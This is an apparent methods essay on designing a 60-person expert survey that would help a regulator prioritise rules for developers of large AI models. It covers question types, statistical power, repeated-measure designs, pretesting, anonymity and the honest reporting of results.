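A busy expert might give a survey about 20 minutes, which is too short to include every type of question, so the designer has to start from the decision the survey should inform. *Standards Best Practices* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), asks researchers to begin with specific, unambiguous objectives. Instead of "find out what experts think about AI safety," the objective could be to help a regulator that can write three new rules for AI developers next year decide which ones to write first and how long they may delay a release.

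| Decision | Question type | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop unpopular practices | Agreement scale, with some statements reversed | Share who agree |
| Put the remaining practices in order | Best and worst of four | Score from -1 to 1 |
| Find an acceptable cost | Yes or no, with a delay that varies at random | Support at each delay |
| Choose between two drafts of a rule | Forced choice | Share who prefer each draft |
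| Divide staff or money | Budget allocation | Typical amount for each practice |
| Estimate an effect | Forecasts with and without the practice | Expected fall in risk |

The regulator in this example needs the first three rows. Forecasts would help too, but 12 practices would require 13 estimates from each expert (one for each practice and one for no practices). Forecasts are better left to a later survey about the few practices that do best.

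### From 50 statements to twelve

The 50 statements from 2023 overlap a good deal. Six are about information security, five ask labs to publish something, and four are about risk management structures such as a chief risk officer. A regulator with three rules to write can use just one statement from each group. It can also drop practices that would be hard to enforce by law, such as avoiding hype.

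The shorter list should include some practices that experts are likely to disagree about, as well as important ones the 2023 list left out. For example, one respondent suggested whistleblower protection in 2023, and it came third among experts' picks in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues.

In the list below, a large model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and each rule would apply to every developer of such models:

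| Rule | What developers would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Company tests | Test each model for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities before release |
| Outside audits | Have an accredited auditor repeat those tests before release |
| Internal models | Assess a model's risks before staff start using it |
| Published assessments | Publish a summary of each risk assessment |
| Incident reports | Report serious accidents to the regulator within 72 hours |
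| Advance notice | Notify the regulator 30 days before each release |
| Security | Pass a yearly outside test of how well they protect model weights |
| Staged release | Limit each new model to 10,000 users for the first month |
| Pauses | Stop training a model that fails a named safety test until the regulator approves |
| Open weights | Get the regulator's approval before publishing a model's weights |
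| Whistleblowers | Let staff report safety concerns to the regulator without penalty |
| Risk officer | Appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

The new wording prevents direct comparison with the answers from 2023. AAPOR's advice on tracking opinion over time is "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." A designer who cares about the trend could add one or two of the old statements word for word.

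### The questionnaire

| Part | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Consent and definitions | 2 |
| Agreement with 12 statements | 4 |
| Best and worst in nine sets of four | 5 |
| One rule with two different delays | 2 |
| Written reasons | 4 |
| Employer, preferred pace of AI development, missing practices | 1 |
| Spare time | 2 |

The agreement part allows 20 seconds per statement, a little more than respondents took in 2023, because the statements are more detailed. A sample question is:

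*The law should require developers of large models to have an accredited auditor repeat their safety tests before each release. (Strongly disagree, somewhat disagree, neither, somewhat agree, strongly agree, I don't know.)*

Each expert would see reversed versions of four of the 12 statements, drawn at random, such as "There is no need for the law to require developers...". Sixty experts would then give 480 ratings of original statements and 240 of reversed ones. If about 85% support the average rule, the margin of error for the average gap between the two versions would be about 6 points, or somewhat more because ratings from the same person are correlated. The survey could therefore detect a strong tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, but not a weak one.

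Experts who oppose a rule should get a short follow-up question about whether they think it is undesirable, unworkable or badly worded. Schuett and colleagues couldn't distinguish these objections in their 2023 survey.

The second part asks for an order of priority, and explains why the regulator can't have everything:

*The regulator can introduce only a few rules next year, and no law yet requires any of these four. Which should it introduce first, and which last? (Outside audits, security, whistleblowers, staged release.)*

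Across the panel, each rule appears 180 times. If everyone answered at random, 95% of the scores would lie between about -0.10 and 0.10. Two rules would need scores about 0.15 apart for the regulator to be fairly confident that one ranks above the other.

The third part adds a cost to one rule:

*Suppose outside audits would delay every new large model, including those of foreign competitors, by [six weeks / six months]. Should the law require them? (Yes, no, I don't know.) What is the main reason for your answer?*

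Every expert answers for both delays, in an order set by computer. After the best-worst sets, experts use a second box for reasons to explain why they would introduce their favourite rule first. With two boxes each, sixty experts would write about 120 short explanations.

The researchers should report the answers about audits separately for experts who want AI development to slow down.

### What 60 experts can show

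A 2023 survey got replies from 55% of the experts invited, and a longer one in 2024 got complete answers from 25%. To get 60 responses, researchers would have to invite about 110 people at the 2023 rate and 240 at the 2024 rate. A short questionnaire therefore helps with recruitment as well as the quality of the answers.

Suppose that 30 of the 60 experts work for AI developers and 30 work elsewhere, and that about half of all the experts support a rule. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

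√(0.25 / 30 + 0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.129

The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 25 points, to be statistically significant. But if the true difference were exactly 25 points, the observed difference would fall below 25 about half the time. The true difference has to be about 35 points, such as 68% support in one group and 33% in the other, for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

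A panel of 60 would miss most realistic disagreements between developers and outsiders. Detecting a 15-point difference would take about 173 people in each group, and that many suitable experts may not agree to take part. The 2023 survey, with 25 lab employees and 13 academics, could have reliably detected only a difference of about 46 points or more.

Testing all 12 rules makes this harder, because one of them may show a large difference by luck. Schuett and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests remaining. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.4%, and the true difference has to be about 47 points for an 80% chance of detection. It is better to choose one or two rules in advance and compare the groups only on those.

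Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, drew random subsamples from three large health survey panels and checked how often an item's median rating matched the full panel's. On average, 81% of the medians matched in subsamples of 60 people and 68% in subsamples of 20. They suggested that 20 to 30 people per type of stakeholder may be enough, which may seem to justify smaller groups.

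That may be enough to describe a group, but comparing groups requires more. A median can also be stable simply because answers cluster at the top of the scale. In 2023, the median answer was "strongly agree" for 28 of the 50 practices.

### Asking the same person twice

Comparing two answers from the same person is often more precise, because people's general attitudes to regulation affect both answers and largely cancel out. Suppose 45 of the 60 experts accept a six-week delay for audits and 25 accept six months. Of the 60, 22 say yes only to six weeks, 2 say yes only to six months, and the rest give the same answer to both. The fall in support is 33 points, with a margin of

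1.96 × √(24 − 20² / 60) / 60 ≈ 14 points

Here 24 is the number of experts whose answers differ, and 20 is the net number who switch from yes to no. If 30 experts had judged the short delay and a different 30 had judged the long one, with the same percentages, the margin would have been about 23 points.

The drawback is that the first question can influence the second answer, by encouraging either consistency or contrast. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reported little or no distortion across six studies of designs that measure the same person more than once. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then tested such designs on 13,163 American adults and found that they shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average but cut the standard error by a median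 of 49%.

That is usually a good tradeoff. If an effect shrinks to 80% of its original size and its standard error shrinks to 51%, the effect becomes about 1.6 times as large relative to its standard error. Getting the same improvement with separate groups would take roughly 2.5 times as many people.

However, experts might be more affected than the public. In part of the study, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since the earlier question. The shrinkage was much greater among those who answered correctly, though they caution that this comparison may be misleading. Experts who read carefully may also remember their first answer and stick to it. Moving the two questions apart probably wouldn't solve this, since Jordan and colleagues found that the distance between questions in a survey made little difference.

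Random order gives researchers a way to check. The experts' first answers alone form an ordinary comparison between two groups of 30, which the second question can't have affected. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show what happens when researchers combine both answers:

combined estimate = true effect + (distortion of the second comparison) / 2

The distortion is the difference between the first question's average influence in one order and its average influence in the other. If answering a first question makes everyone equally stricter, the distortion is zero. If answering a first question makes the second comparison overstate the fall in support by 10 points, the combined estimate overstates the fall by 5 points.

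Liu and Zhang advise against testing for distortion and combining the answers if the test finds none, because the test is weak. When they added a distortion nearly three quarters the size of the effect under study to data from 453 people, the test missed it. They recommend explaining why any distortion should be small and reporting how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example about delays, the fall of 33 points has a margin of 14, so the second comparison would have to exaggerate the fall by about 40 points before the combined result could be due to chance.

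### Before the survey opens

AAPOR recommends testing a questionnaire with people similar to the respondents. For this survey, five half-hour interviews would be a reasonable start, including at least two with current or former employees of AI developers. The interviewer should ask open questions such as "What did you take 'delay' to mean?", because people readily agree with an interpretation the interviewer suggests. Another five people can then complete the whole form to check the timing and the choice of delays.

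The testers should come from outside the research team. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist for reporting consensus studies in health research. The project's two founders piloted the survey used to develop it. This kind of pilot can catch typing and formatting errors, but people who already know what a question is supposed to mean are unlikely to misread it.

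A computer should shuffle the 12 statements, the nine sets and the rules within each set, partly because tired respondents may give less thought to whatever comes last. The three main parts can stay in the same order for everyone, since AAPOR suggests asking general questions before specific ones. Experts will then rate audits with no stated delay before they see the question that states one. Comparing those two results is therefore risky, but comparing six weeks with six months is still sound because everyone has seen the same earlier parts.

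Every question should offer "I don't know" or let the respondent skip it. AAPOR warns that people may leave a survey that forces them to answer, and losing even a few people matters in a small panel. The data file should record a skipped question differently from "I don't know", because someone may skip a question out of haste or caution rather than ignorance.

Anonymity is particularly important for developers' employees, who may be criticising their employer's policy. If 30 employees come from five companies, each company has only six on average, so a job title or length of service could identify someone. The survey should therefore ask only whether the respondent works for a developer. Schuett and colleagues collected names and opinions on separate forms, and they paraphrased respondents' suggestions before publishing them. Paraphrasing has become more important because AI tools may be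 able to recognise a person's writing style. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) tells researchers to consider the capabilities of readily available AI tools before releasing information about participants.

The researchers should also register their analysis plan publicly before collecting answers. The plan should list the main comparisons, how "I don't know" answers will be treated, and the minimum support a rule needs to stay on the list. Gattrell and colleagues, for example, decided in advance that an item needed 80% agreement from at least 20 people. If researchers set the minimum after seeing the answers, they could choose one that keeps a rule they favour.

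Registering a survey in advance doesn't guarantee a sound analysis. Schuett and colleagues registered theirs and listed their departures from the plan, but their paper still contains the doubtful comparison between lab employees and academics. Running the full analysis on made-up answers before the survey opens would give a statistician a chance to find such a problem.

### Reporting the results

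The exact wording of a statement should appear next to its percentage, because "75% support audits" could mean support for audits with no stated drawback or for audits that cause a six-week delay. AAPOR's code also requires researchers to publish anything shown earlier in the survey that could have influenced the answers, which here includes the definitions and the agreement part.

Each percentage needs an interval and an explanation of what the interval assumes. The usual formulas treat the panel as a random draw from a larger group of similar experts, but the researchers chose whom to invite. AAPOR (2016) lists the simple random sample formula among four common approaches for samples that are not random. The 2026 code allows intervals for such samples only if researchers describe the underlying model and how they validated its assumptions, which is hard to do for a hand-picked panel. Researchers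 who can't meet this standard should say so and give the raw counts, so that readers can see when the results for two rules differ by only two or three people.

Results from choice questions need a chance baseline. If everyone picked at random from a set of four rules, each rule would be the first choice 25% of the time, so a rule that is chosen first 30% of the time is only slightly above chance.

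Researchers should also disclose who paid for the survey and who might profit from its results. Gekker and colleagues went further by telling their peer reviewers about the authors' commercial interests and asking whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured those interests. For a survey on audits, someone independent could check the list of rules for similar bias before the survey goes out.

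An agreement share should never appear as a priority. Suppose a newspaper summarises the 2023 survey like this:

*Outside audits are AI experts' top priority, with 98% in favour.*

The percentage is right, but the survey didn't ask about priorities. An accurate version would be:

*In 2023, 50 of 51 selected experts agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Six other practices had equally high agreement. The survey did not ask which should come first or how long a delay would be acceptable.*

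The new survey could support a stronger claim. With invented results, it might be:

*Experts chose outside audits as the first rule to introduce in 45% of the sets that included them, compared with 25% expected by chance. Of the 60 experts, 45 would require audits if they delayed every new large model by six weeks, and 25 would if the delay were six months.*
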